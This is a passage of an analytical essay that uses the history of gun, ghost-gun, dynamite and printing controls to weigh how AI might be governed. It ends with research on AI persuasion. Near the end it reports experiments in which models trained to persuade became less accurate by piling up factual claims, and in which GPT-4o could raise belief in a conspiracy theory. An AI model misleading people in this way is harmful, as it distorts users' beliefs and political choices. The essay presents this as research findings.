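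Armed civilians sometimes stop a gunman. The FBI studied 160 attacks between 2000 and 2013 in which a gunman was shooting people in a public place. Armed people who were not police officers ended five of them by exchanging fire, and four of those involved security guards. Unarmed people restrained the gunman in 21. Lott says that the FBI overlooks many cases in which armed civilians intervened. But even a much higher number would not show that defenders offset the harm done by attackers overall, because the same policy that arms defenders may also lead to more attacks. The best current evidence is that more people carrying guns in the United States has led to somewhat more violence, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

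### From the factory to the owner

American gun law mainly controls guns at a series of points between the factory and the owner. Since 1968, anyone in the business of making guns has needed a federal license. Legitimate manufacturers are few enough for officials to find and inspect, though in 2005 Congress shielded them from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns.

Licensed dealers must keep records of their buyers, and federal inspectors can examine those records. A state with strict gun laws still depends on dealers in other states. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) cites official figures showing that 42% of the guns that police recovered and traced in California in 2025 came from out-of-state dealers.

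When police recover a gun, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can use its serial number to trace it. The ATF asks the maker where it sent the gun, then follows the records to the dealer and the first buyer. The trace often ends there because federal law does not require private owners to record later sales.

Dealers must also run a background check for criminal convictions and other legal bars to owning a gun. Federal law doesn't require a check when one private owner sells to another in the same state, but many states do.

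Ammunition could be the most useful point of control, because owners use it up and must buy more. Federal law doesn't require a background check to buy it. California voters approved that requirement in 2016, but according to *Newsom signs new gun control laws* (Zinshteyn, 2026), a federal appeals court has not yet made a final ruling on whether it is constitutional.

### Guns without makers or dealers

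Americans have long been free to make guns for their own use, but for most of that time few did so because metalworking takes skill. Then companies began selling kits with a nearly finished frame, the part that federal law treats as the gun, which a buyer could complete with a drill. 3D printers later made the frame easy to produce from scratch. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) puts the number of 3D printers worldwide at about 30,000 in 2012 and more than 3 million now, with some models costing a few hundred dollars. Making a gun without anyone's permission now takes much less skill, though the price of a factory-made handgun has not collapsed in the same way.

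The result is a "ghost gun", which has no serial number for police to trace if they find it after a crime. Its owner is also its maker, so there is no manufacturer to inspect. No dealer records the sale or runs a background check, unless the law treats the kit as a gun. A home maker can also supply other people. Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, describes a San Jose case in which an 18-year-old's bedroom held two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns.

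Ammunition is the only one of these chokepoints that 3D printing at home leaves mostly intact, because a plastic printer can't make gunpowder or primers. Many printed guns also need a metal barrel and slide, which the maker has to buy. But a determined person can get past these obstacles. The man who shot the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 built his gun from metal pipes and mixed his own powder. Very few people in Japan have done anything similar, even though pipes are cheap there.

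In 2017 American police reported to federal authorities that they had recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes. In 2023 the number was nearly 27,500, according to a Justice Department report cited by ABC News. The report has no separate count of 3D-printed guns. Part of the seventeenfold rise may have come from police learning to recognize and report privately made guns.

More recent local figures are less alarming. *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reports that New York City police seized 10 ghost guns in 2020 and 293 in 2025. By August 10, 2026, they had seized 199, up from 168 in the same period of 2025 but down from 304 in that period of 2024. In California, police recovered 17% fewer ghost guns from crimes in 2025 than in 2024, and 37% fewer than in 2021.

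New York's police attribute the decline to enforcement, lawsuits against sellers, and laws passed in 2022 and 2025 that restricted shipments into the city. They also say they are still finding more 3D-printed guns. If they are right, the rules worked on companies that mailed parts, but some makers switched to 3D printing, which leaves no company to sue. Even so, the city's shootings were at a record low in 2026, and ghost guns made up only about 6% of the guns police seized. Many of the people caught with a ghost gun might otherwise have carried an ordinary illegal gun.

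In 2022 the ATF tried to bring gun kits back into the ordinary system by requiring serial numbers on them and background checks for their buyers. Judge Reed O'Connor of Texas struck the rule down, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025 in Bondi v. VanDerStok. The court held that the word "weapon" in the 1968 law can cover an unfinished object whose intended function is clear, as Farrar explains in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*.

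That decision was about what Congress had authorized, so the regulation could still be challenged as unconstitutional. In August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*, O'Connor ruled against it again. He found that it was so vague it violated the Fifth Amendment, and that it conflicted with the Second Amendment because early Americans made guns at home without restriction. Control over kits therefore depends on how judges interpret 18th-century history as well as on what is technically possible.

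### Printers that refuse

In May 2026 New York became the first state to regulate 3D printers themselves. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines "blocking technology" as a system that stops every print job until an algorithm has determined that the file would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Its definition of a printer includes machines that cut shapes out of solid material. The state may build a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with companies that develop the algorithms. The law requires safeguards for the library, which would be useful to people trying to print guns.

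New York will not require any of this soon. A group of experts has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, officials then have nine months to write rules, and the sales ban starts a year after that, in 2029 at the earliest if everyone takes the full time. If the experts decide that blocking isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until they decide that it is. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the companion section on sales, exempts buyers with both state and federal gun licenses. Separate provisions make it a felony to manufacture a ghost gun, or to distribute the code for printing one without the right licenses.

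California's version, which the governor signed in September 2026, is weaker. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), any sales ban depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. From July 2027, the state's justice department must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue guidance, and a sales ban follows a year later. If no standard exists by July 2029, the department can stop checking. Earlier drafts, preserved in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), would have banned sales from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the block in order to make guns, but legislators removed both provisions. Existing printers are exempt, according to Morales (2026) in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes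 law*.

The governor signed nine other gun bills with it. The best known will require residents who buy a gun to take a safety class of at least four hours, starting in 2029. Others deal with protective orders, storage and people who may not legally own guns. These bills rely on the older chokepoints, where the state has more experience.

Alvin Bragg, Manhattan's chief prosecutor, told ABC7 New York (*New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026) that blocking the printing of gun parts could be a "complete game changer". A manager at Physna, which develops shape-search software, said the method is mature and ready to use. Bill Decker, executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, said his group supports the legislation but "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards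 Requirement* (2026), Stevenson argues that reliable detection is impossible because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless objects. If the software allows a model of a hand drill, Stevenson writes, people will design guns that look like drills. Stevenson concludes that ASTM will never publish a standard and that California's law will have no effect.

False alarms are a problem even for a good detector. Suppose, for illustration, that one print job in 100,000 is a gun part, and that the software catches 99% of gun parts but also blocks 1% of everything else. It would stop about 1,000 innocent jobs for every gun part. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the number of innocent jobs it blocks, but it would also miss more gun parts.

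In *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme*, Mir and Braun (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, object that the mandate also threatens privacy, speech and consumer rights. The EFF warns that under New York's law, established printer companies could dominate the expert group and profit from rules that shut out competitors. It adds that the law has no safeguard against the most intrusive ways of scanning people's files.

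The best argument for blocking is that it could discourage most would-be makers even if it isn't reliable. Farrar notes that laws have often changed behavior by removing the easy option, and that supporters are betting blocking will do the same. This is plausible for a teenager with a new printer and a downloaded file, but a skilled maker can keep an old printer, replace the software on a new one or buy a printer in another state.

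### What carries over to AI

A company that runs a chatbot is somewhat like a licensed gun dealer, while someone who runs an open-weight model at home is more like the owner of a ghost gun. New York's experience with mail-order parts suggests that rules on suppliers can reduce misuse even when skilled people can get around them, though some users will move to sources the rules don't cover. Software that blocks a 3D printer from making gun parts closely resembles the safeguards in an AI model. Both have to classify requests by their content, will block some innocent users, and are weakest when the user controls the machine.

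The research on right-to-carry laws is also relevant to Zuckerberg's hope that universal access will favor defenders. It shows that giving a tool to mostly well-meaning people can increase harm if attackers obtain it from them or if it makes the police less effective. But it measures the effects of handguns in the United States, and AI may not have similar side effects.

Guns differ from AI most in how far one person can multiply the harm. Someone has to make each gun, carry it to the victim and fire it. The man who killed 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017, in the deadliest shooting by one person in American history, had more than twenty guns in his hotel room, but he could fire only one or two at a time, and the attack ended with his death. Explosives had already loosened this limit, and software loosens it much further, since a criminal can copy a working attack at almost no cost and run it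 against thousands of computers in other countries. In the essay that Open Forum reprinted, Wroe grants that AI is not just a weapon. He compares the case for open models to believing one could hand out copies of the best hackers' brains and give them loftier intentions.

Copying can also help defenders, because a programmer who fixes a flaw can protect everyone who installs the update. Guns last for decades, and a government that changes its mind about access has to collect them one by one, as Australia did. A government could not collect the copies of an open-weight model this way.

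## How was dynamite brought under control?

Before the 1860s, wrecking a building usually took an army's artillery or barrels of gunpowder. With dynamite, one person could do it using a package small enough to carry under a coat.

Alfred Nobel, a Swedish chemist and manufacturer, patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer alternative to nitroglycerin, a liquid explosive that miners and builders already used but that a jolt could set off. Stubblefield (2026), in *Dynamite*, recounts how freight inspectors in San Francisco opened a leaking crate of nitroglycerin in 1866, causing an explosion that destroyed the building and killed 15 people. California seized private stocks and banned transport of the liquid, and several countries prohibited it altogether. Dynamite was much less likely to explode by accident, so it escaped these bans and spread quickly.

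American shops sold dynamite by the case to anyone who walked in. In 1903 the manager of a New York explosives company complained about this and asked for a law binding on all sellers. Governments hesitated to restrict a product that mines and railways valued so highly, Boyd Brown explains in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a collection of scholars' reviews of Audrey Kurth Cronin's history of terrorism and technology, *Power to the People*. Nobel couldn't control the trade through his patents either, because competitors copied him, and eventually there were as many as 125 varieties.

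Armies found dynamite unsuitable for artillery, so revolutionaries did more than generals to develop it as a weapon. In 1881 the Russian group People's Will killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb, and Irish nationalists with American money began a four-year bombing campaign in British cities. Anarchists, who wanted to abolish the state, also used bombs across Europe and the United States. In 1892 a Frenchman known as Ravachol bombed Paris apartment buildings. He missed his intended victims, but he terrified the city's middle class and inspired others to attack cafés and the Chamber of Deputies. The historian Richard Bach Jensen estimates that anarchist attacks killed about 150 people outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. Revolutionary violence killed far more people in Russia.

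### Bombs and factories

Cronin and her assistants collected reports of 1,291 bombings from this era. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, writes that the vast majority happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Stiles (2023), in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, gives the distance as 200 miles for Europe and infers that bombers used dynamite made and sold fairly close by.

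That is plausible, but 150 miles is a loose test. A circle with that radius covers about 70,000 square miles, more than England and Wales combined. Manufacturers also built near mines, railways and ports, in the same regions that had big cities, bitter strikes and newspapers that reported bombings, so the locations of other industries, such as brewing, might match the attacks about as well. A stronger test would compare bombings in a region before and after its first factory opened, or in districts near a factory and equally industrial districts farther away.

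Even then, the result would show only that supply affected where people attacked and which weapons they used. Dynamite had been on sale for more than a decade before the bombing campaigns of 1881, and production kept growing long after the anarchists stopped. Access to dynamite made the bombings easier, but it can't by itself explain why they began or ended.

The counts are uncertain too. Hammes reports 216 bombings by American anarchists and unionists between 1867 and 1934, but also cites a 1908 newspaper report of one bombing a month in Chicago. At that rate, Chicago alone would have reached 216 in eighteen years. Stubblefield repeats a figure of 7,000 bombings in New York City over thirty years and calls most of them political, but many were probably extortion by criminal gangs.

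### Open and closed innovation

In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin distinguishes between closed and open technological revolutions. In a closed revolution, scientific or military elites can limit access to technologies such as nuclear weapons and radar, because these take large investment and difficult research and because governments keep them secret. In an open revolution, commerce spreads the technology, and private people can buy it, pass it on and find new uses for it. She places dynamite in the last great open period before our own, and thinks today's digital technologies have more in common with dynamite than with nuclear weapons or tanks.

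Access to a technology can loosen or tighten over time. The Soviet Union kept the Kalashnikov rifle secret for years before letting its allies manufacture it. Dynamite was once sold in shops, but now only licensed people may handle it.

Some reviewers questioned how much the distinction could guide policy. Deborah Avant objected that low cost and ease of use attract terrorists to a technology but also make it useful to everyone else. Jennifer Spindel pointed out that Nobel collected no information about who used his dynamite, whereas a Chinese drone maker received its drones' location each time they took off. Like Nobel, the developer of an open-weight model has little information about who uses it, but a company that runs a chatbot can collect such information, much as the drone maker did.

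### Licenses, possession and police

Britain's first controls were meant mainly to prevent accidents. The *Explosives Act, 1875* (Irish Statute Book) required a license to open a gunpowder factory or storage magazine. Applicants had to send the government a plan of the site, advertise the proposal and answer objections at a local hearing. Anyone who made gunpowder without a license could be fined £100 a day, but anyone could keep up to thirty pounds of it for private use. The Act applied similar rules to dynamite.

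A licensing system does little against people who avoid the legal trade. In early 1883, Irish bombers were secretly making nitroglycerin in a Birmingham shop. By most accounts, the police found them because an employee of a chemical supplier thought their orders were suspicious. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary told the House of Commons on April 5 that a man from Birmingham had been caught in London that morning with nearly 200 pounds of what seemed to be nitroglycerin.

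Four days later, both houses passed the Explosive Substances Act in one evening. It allowed a life sentence for causing a dangerous explosion, 20 years for intending one, and 14 years for possessing explosives or their ingredients in suspicious circumstances. Lord Salisbury, who led the opposition in the House of Lords, objected that the ingredients included sawdust, alcohol and chemicals that photographers used. The Lord Chancellor replied, according to Hansard, that if the police had to ignore ingredients there "might as well be no Bill at all". He said innocent owners would be safe because a prosecution required reasonable suspicion and the Attorney General's consent.

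Salisbury also protested that Parliament was acting in a panic and that an emergency could justify only a temporary law. The Lord Chancellor answered that this conspiracy might pass, but the substances and the ability to use them would remain. The Spectator's *The Dynamite Bill* made the same argument that week, and suggested that the government could buy every dynamite factory in the country if the law proved too weak. The Act is still in force, so Salisbury was right that its powers would outlast the emergency. The Act did not stop the campaign at once, and bombs exploded at Scotland Yard in 1884 and at the Tower of London and Parliament in January 1885.

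Political policing grew alongside these laws. London's police set up a Special Irish Branch in 1883, and European police forces began to share intelligence on anarchists. Stiles reports that Cronin considers this sharing essential to the movement's defeat. But governments also punished people for their opinions and associates. France made anarchist propaganda a crime in 1893 and 1894, and imprisoned writers who had never handled a bomb. Prosecutors never identified who threw a bomb at police in Chicago's Haymarket Square in 1886, but a jury convicted eight anarchists of murder and Illinois hanged four of them.

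In 1919 a bomb damaged the home of the US Attorney General, A. Mitchell Palmer. Over the following months federal agents arrested thousands of suspected radicals, many without warrants, and the government deported more than 500 people. These Palmer Raids did not prevent the worst attack of the period, a September 1920 bombing on Wall Street that killed more than 30 people.

The United States was much slower to control dynamite itself. *Regulation of Explosives in the United States* (Munroe, 1921) describes the production and possession of explosives as uncontrolled when the First World War began. Congress introduced federal licenses in 1917, but only as a wartime measure. Permanent federal licensing of manufacturers and dealers began in 1970, 84 years after Haymarket, following a new wave of bombings by other radicals. Since 2003 every buyer has needed a federal license or permit. Britain,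 by comparison, passed its possession law about two years after the Irish campaign began.

As commercial explosives became harder to get, bombers increasingly made their own. Most of the recent attacks listed in the National Academies' *History of High-Profile Bombing Attacks* (2018) involved homemade mixtures. Governments therefore went back to controlling ingredients, now usually called precursors. Since 2014 the European Union has restricted the sale of certain chemicals to the public and required sellers to report suspicious purchases, much as the Birmingham supplier's employee did in 1883. In the United States, Congress voted in 2007 to register buyers of the type of fertilizer used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. More than a decade later, officials still had not put the system into effect. Farmers buy this fertilizer by the ton, which makes its sale hard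 to control.

### A law against instructions

The Oklahoma City bombing also led to an attempt to control knowledge. In 1995 Senator Dianne Feinstein of California proposed a ban on distributing bomb-making information, aimed mainly at the internet. Her first draft would have punished anyone who distributed information with reason to know it could be used to make a bomb. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1995) that this draft would have made newspapers liable for describing the Oklahoma City bomb. In June the Senate adopted a narrower version, which applied only if the people who distributed the information intended or knew that the bomb would be used for a crime.

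Even that took four more years to become law. In an April 1996 speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *Terrorism Prevention Act* (1996), Feinstein complained that the House had removed the ban from that year's terrorism bill, but she was pleased that the bill let the Treasury require tracing markers in explosives. Congress also ordered a study from the U.S. Department of Justice. The resulting report, *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997), found that anyone interested could readily find bomb-making instructions. It also distinguished publishing lawfully obtained information to the world from helping another person commit a crime. The First Amendment protects publishing much more strongly.

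Feinstein tried again in 1997, and succeeded in 1999 after the Columbine High School massacre, whose perpetrators had built bombs. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* explains that the law forbids teaching someone to make or use a bomb if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a federal crime of violence, or knows that the student is planning such a crime. In 2020, for example, a court sentenced an American soldier, Jarrett Smith, to 30 months in prison for giving bomb-making instructions to people he met online, one of whom was an undercover agent.

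The law left general bomb-making instructions in circulation. Hammes writes that the men who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 used an article from an al-Qaeda magazine, and The Daily Dot reported that in 2015 Feinstein was still asking for such guides to be removed from the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, cite her first draft of the law as a warning against hasty restrictions. The law's history can also be read as a success for ordinary lawmaking, since legislators and civil-liberties lawyers narrowed a very broad ban to one that punishes people who knowingly help a bomber.

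Bombings in the United States have remained fairly rare even though instructions are easy to find. This suggests that a country can tolerate a lot of dangerous information if it controls materials, investigates plots and has few people who want to use bombs. The rarity of bombings is weaker evidence about chatbots, because they can correct a beginner's mistakes as well as give instructions. A user may also tell a chatbot what he is planning, as a student might tell the teacher in the 1999 law.

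### Why did the bombings stop?

Hammes, following Cronin, credits regulation with reducing dynamite attacks in Europe. He adds that bombings continued in the United States because it lacked regulation, and stopped only when the country dealt with their social causes. This contrast is the best evidence for controls on materials, but Europe and the United States also differed in their police, labor laws and politics.

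The timing within each country suggests that the controls mattered less. Britain had already been licensing explosives factories for six years when the Irish bombing campaign began. The campaign ended in 1885, after many arrests and as Irish nationalists turned more to Parliament. In France, Ravachol's group stole its dynamite from a quarry. The French attacks subsided after 1894, by which time the police had broken up many anarchist circles and many remaining activists were moving into trade unions. *No one is safe*, a history of the French attacks, describes the movement's followers as unemployed young men in a recession, so a better economy may have helped too. Anarchist bombings in the United States also faded by the 1930s, although the wartime licenses had lapsed and Congress had not replaced them with a permanent federal system. Deportations, limits on immigration and legal protection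 for unions seem more likely causes.

Some attackers also changed weapons. An anarchist stabbed the French president, Sadi Carnot, in 1894, and another shot US President William McKinley in 1901. Controls on dynamite could not have saved either man, but they matter for attacks on crowds, where a knife or pistol is usually much less effective than a bomb.

Policing and the decline of the movements probably did most to end this wave of bombings. Controls on materials did more to hinder later bombers, who had to steal commercial explosives or learn to make their own, which gave them more chances to fail or get caught. The Lord Chancellor's argument for a permanent law is therefore more convincing than Hammes's contrast between Europe and America.

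An ordinary person can no longer buy a case of dynamite in a shop, but mines and quarries still use explosives in enormous quantities, so society kept nearly all the benefits. Few people miss the wider access, because few ever had a use for dynamite, and those who do can get a license through their work. A similar license for AI in general would burden a far larger group, most of whom use it for harmless things. A license that covered only a few dangerous capabilities would be closer to the rules on dynamite, if someone could separate those capabilities from the rest.

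## What could governments still control once printing was cheap?

Governments could license dynamite with little inconvenience to the public because few people had a use for it, but books had buyers in every town. Rulers who wanted to stop some books without losing the rest had to hold someone in the trade responsible. Over two centuries, they assigned that responsibility to bishops, booksellers, master printers and authors.

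### A price that halved every thirty years

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Book prices fell by two-thirds over the next fifty years, according to Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). In a later article for the London School of Economics, he and Skipper Seabold found that prices kept falling by 2.4% a year for more than a century, a rate that halves a price about every 29 years. After adjusting for changes in the books themselves, they put the fall at 1.7% a year. Printing made it profitable to sell shorter, simpler books to poorer and less literate readers, according to *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025).

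Dittmar finds that about 200 of more than 1,000 European cities had presses by 1500. Fourie estimates in *What is an Incunabulum?* that printers produced about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years of printing and almost 200 million in the next hundred.

The price of AI has fallen more than a hundred times faster than the price of printing did. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked what companies charged to run a language model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a fixed test. The price of processing roughly 750,000 words fell from $20 in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024, halving about every three months. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that 700 million or more people were using leading AI systems each week. A sixteenth-century ruler who misjudged the press had a lifetime to correct the mistake, but governments today may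 have much less time. The two prices measure different things, though, because printing made it cheap to copy an existing text, while a language model makes it cheap to write a new one for each reader.

Dittmar shows that printers kept the hard part of their technology, casting the type, to themselves, although Brookings describes Gutenberg's press as open-source technology. Nobody is known to have published a description of the casting process until 1540, so for ninety years printing depended on a skill that rulers might have policed. Many rulers wanted to attract printers instead. According to the economist Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2012), the Church was one of the trade's biggest early customers and ordered indulgences, ordinances and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks.

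### Approval before printing

In May 1515 Pope Leo X and a church council required approval for every new book. In the Fifth Lateran Council's *On printing books*, Leo praised the invention for giving people many books cheaply, but feared it was being "misused". A printer needed a signed warrant from the inquisitor and from the bishop or his delegate, who had to issue it promptly and free of charge. Anyone who printed without one faced excommunication, a fine of 100 ducats, a year's suspension from printing and the burning of his books.

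The scheme depended on the judgment of bishops and inquisitors, and one inquisitor might condemn a book that another had accepted, as the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *May 4* notes. The decree also needed local governments willing to enforce it. Two years after the decree, Martin Luther wrote his Ninety-five Theses against Church abuses, and printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon issued them. Rubin reports that 30 of Luther's publications sold over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Books were heavy and expensive to move, so printers seldom shipped large numbers to distant cities. A printer who wanted to sell a pamphlet from another city usually got hold of a copy and reprinted it, which a guard searching wagons for crates of books would have missed.

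Catholic authorities then issued lists of forbidden books so that every printer and bookseller would know what not to handle. The University of Paris published one in 1544, Louvain in 1546 and Rome in 1559. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) compares authors on the Paris list with authors who were not on it, before and after 1544. The number of printed books by the forbidden authors fell by more than two-thirds relative to the others. Some of that fall may be due to book burning, since a catalogue of known editions will miss books that disappeared completely, but the lists clearly had some effect.

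Determined readers could still get forbidden books, which went underground or came from presses beyond the censors' reach, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*. Enforcement also depended on politics. Venice was one of Europe's great printing centers, and its printers faced very little censorship until 1547. The technology stayed the same, but the balance of power in Europe then shifted and the republic came to new terms with the pope, according to *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* by Comino, Galasso and Graziano.

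The Church tried to control readers too. The rules that followed the Council of Trent, reproduced by Fordham University, required anyone who wanted to read the Bible in their own language to get permission from a bishop or inquisitor. The Church's Index of banned books stayed in effect until 1966, though people often ignored it, according to EBSCO's *Paul III Establishes the Index of Prohibited Books*.

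Censorship suppressed much besides heresy. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) modeled the careers of scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They estimate that their measure of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher without censorship. In their model, banning just 18% of unorthodox books was enough to cut the share of unorthodox authors from 52% to 29%. About half the damage came from talented people moving to safe subjects. These figures suggest that a ban can discourage far more work than it forbids, though they depend on the model's assumptions.

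The longest delay was in the Ottoman Empire, where no Muslim printer published books in Turkish until the 1720s. Historians disagree about whether official bans or weak demand did more to cause it.

### Letting the trade police itself

England's rulers relied on a guild, the Stationers' Company, to help control printing. The Company represented London's booksellers and printers. It had held a near monopoly on printing since 1557, and in return it searched for illegal presses. The Licensing Act of 1662 required approval before publication and aimed to reduce the country's master printers to twenty and its master typefounders to four. Anyone who set up a press had to notify the Company, and printers had to put their names on their books.

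Control was weak, even though a government can in theory easily watch twenty workshops, because the Stationers' Company cared more about its profits than about sedition. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) recounts that Roger L'Estrange, the official in charge of the press, thought the printers and booksellers he depended on were undermining control. The Act lapsed between 1679 and 1685, and in 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew it, for reasons that had little to do with free speech. Members complained, as the philosopher John Locke had, that the Company abused its monopoly on classical authors, and they added that the Act had never achieved its purpose.

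The Commons also pointed out that the common law could punish the writers of seditious books after publication. From then on, the government stopped trying to read everything before it was printed and relied on punishing the people it could identify. Many writers stayed anonymous, so officials offered rewards and prosecuted printers. After Daniel Defoe published an anonymous satire on religious intolerance in 1702, the government advertised £50 for his capture and put him in the pillory three times. In 1719 it hanged a teenage printer, John Matthews, for a pamphlet supporting the exiled Stuarts. Parliament also taxed newspapers from 1712, which pushed their price back up.

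This history only partly supports Brookings' advice to give up on controlling the technology itself. Rulers controlled presses fairly well where printers were few and officials wanted to enforce the rules, but they could do little about presses in the next country. Governments are in much the same position with open-weight models, except that a copy now crosses the border in minutes.

### Did printing cause the Reformation?

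Leo was right that printing would spread heresy, but it is hard to measure how much. In Rubin's data, cities that had a press by 1500 were, if anything, less likely to become Protestant than others. That comparison is misleading because printers tended to settle in large cities and bishops' seats, where the Church was strong.

Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of the press. The first printers had worked with Gutenberg and spread outward from his workshop there, so a city near Mainz was more likely to get a press, whatever its people thought of the pope. If nearby cities also turned Protestant more often than distant cities of similar size, with similar institutions and equally far from Luther's base in Wittenberg, the press was the likely reason. By this method, a press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 44 points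 in 1560 and 29 points in 1600. The published version, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), gives 29 points as the minimum effect by 1600.

Those effects are suspiciously large. When Rubin applied the same controls without using the distance from Mainz, he found no clear effect in 1530 and only about 10 points in 1560 and 1600. A different statistical method gave a negative but statistically insignificant effect for 1600. The large estimates hold only if distance from Mainz affected religion through printing alone, but Mainz lies in the German lands where the Reformation began, so being near it could have affected a town's religion in other ways. The historians Pettegree and Hall also doubt that the German pattern fits the rest of Europe.

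Dittmar and Seabold report in their LSE article that Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printers were competing just before Luther appeared. They also found that book prices fell by 25% when one more printing firm entered a city. A ruler who allowed only one printer in a city may therefore have slowed the Reformation there without banning anything.

### A handbook for witch-hunters

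Harari partly blames printing for the witch hunts, in which European courts tried about 90,000 people and executed about 45,000 between 1450 and 1750. People had believed in witches long before printing. In 1487 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook in which he argued that witches were an organized threat and told judges how to interrogate and convict them. Printers in nine cities produced 28 editions.

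Sociologists have compared the dates of these editions with the date of the first witch trial in each of 553 Central European cities. About a quarter of the cities held at least one trial. When the number of editions in the previous ten years rose from its average of about one to nearly three, the odds that a city would hold its first trial went up by about 30%. Trials in nearby cities and links to important trading towns also made a first trial more likely.

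The main weakness of this result is that every city has the same count of recent editions in any given year, so anything else that changed across the whole region at the same time could produce the same pattern. The result would be more convincing if cities close to the printers had been more likely to hold trials, but the researchers found no such relationship. This doesn't rule out an effect, because books travel and nobody knows how many copies went where. Printers may also have been supplying a public that already wanted witches punished, although only five of the nine printing cities held any trials. The handbook probably helped the hunts spread, but nobody can say by how much.

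Requiring approval before printing would not have stopped Kramer's witch-hunting manual, because censors look for what their employers fear, and their employers feared witches. Kramer printed the book with a papal bull and an endorsement from theologians at the University of Cologne, which the pope had authorized in 1479 to punish printers of heretical books.

### Did it turn out well?

The common view that printing turned out well, despite the fears of the powerful, is hard to dispute over five centuries. Printing brought large gains even in its first century. Dittmar finds that cities with a press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the next hundred years than similar cities without one. But people accused of witchcraft waited much longer to benefit. The great witch hunt in Würzburg took place in the late 1620s, almost 180 years after Gutenberg's invention.

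Much of what rulers feared from printing wasn't misuse. Luther wanted to reform the Church, and Protestants count his success as one of printing's benefits. The Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants in the Low Countries between 1523 and 1555, but that harm came from trying to suppress the new ideas. The religious wars that followed killed millions. Pamphlets helped inflame them, but so did dynastic rivalry and disputes over Church property, and no one has found a credible way to divide the blame. Kramer's handbook is a clearer case of misuse, because he wrote it to get people executed, though he believed they deserved it.

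These old fears are therefore a poor reason to dismiss worries about AI misuse, because they were mostly about something else. The popes worried about losing authority over belief, and they did lose much of it. They were wrong to see that as a disaster for everyone, but we can learn little from their error about whether a warning of fraud or sabotage is mistaken.

### Words need a reader

Except for practical instructions, such as a recipe for a bomb, printed words do harm only by persuading readers, and other writers can try to persuade those readers of the opposite. The physician Johann Weyer attacked the witch trials in print in 1563, and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee argued in 1631 that torture would make anyone confess. Courts eventually stopped accepting confessions made under torture. But Weyer's reply came 76 years after Kramer's book, and it could save an accused woman only if it convinced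 her judge.

Printing can therefore help predict only some kinds of AI misuse. A forged picture can humiliate a person even if nobody believes it, and a program that breaks into a hospital's computers does not have to persuade anyone. Printing is a closer comparison for propaganda, which AI writes well. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing.

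Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) reported much larger experiments in the journal Science, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. A conversation changed opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than a single written message did. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, because the models persuaded people by making many factual claims.

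Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests before real elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. These effects are large compared with those of political advertisements, but the researchers had recruited people to talk with a chatbot about politics, while a propagandist has to find an audience first.

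Evidence from actual influence operations is less dramatic. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website with Russian ties that began using an OpenAI model to produce articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. In 2025, OpenAI also described many operations that used its models and reached few real people. Ben Nimmo, who led its investigations, said using AI had not generally brought them more engagement. However, these are only the operations OpenAI caught, and better ones may have gone unnoticed.

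Replies can also counter AI persuasion. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as it could lower it. When a corrective conversation followed the misleading one, the new belief went away.

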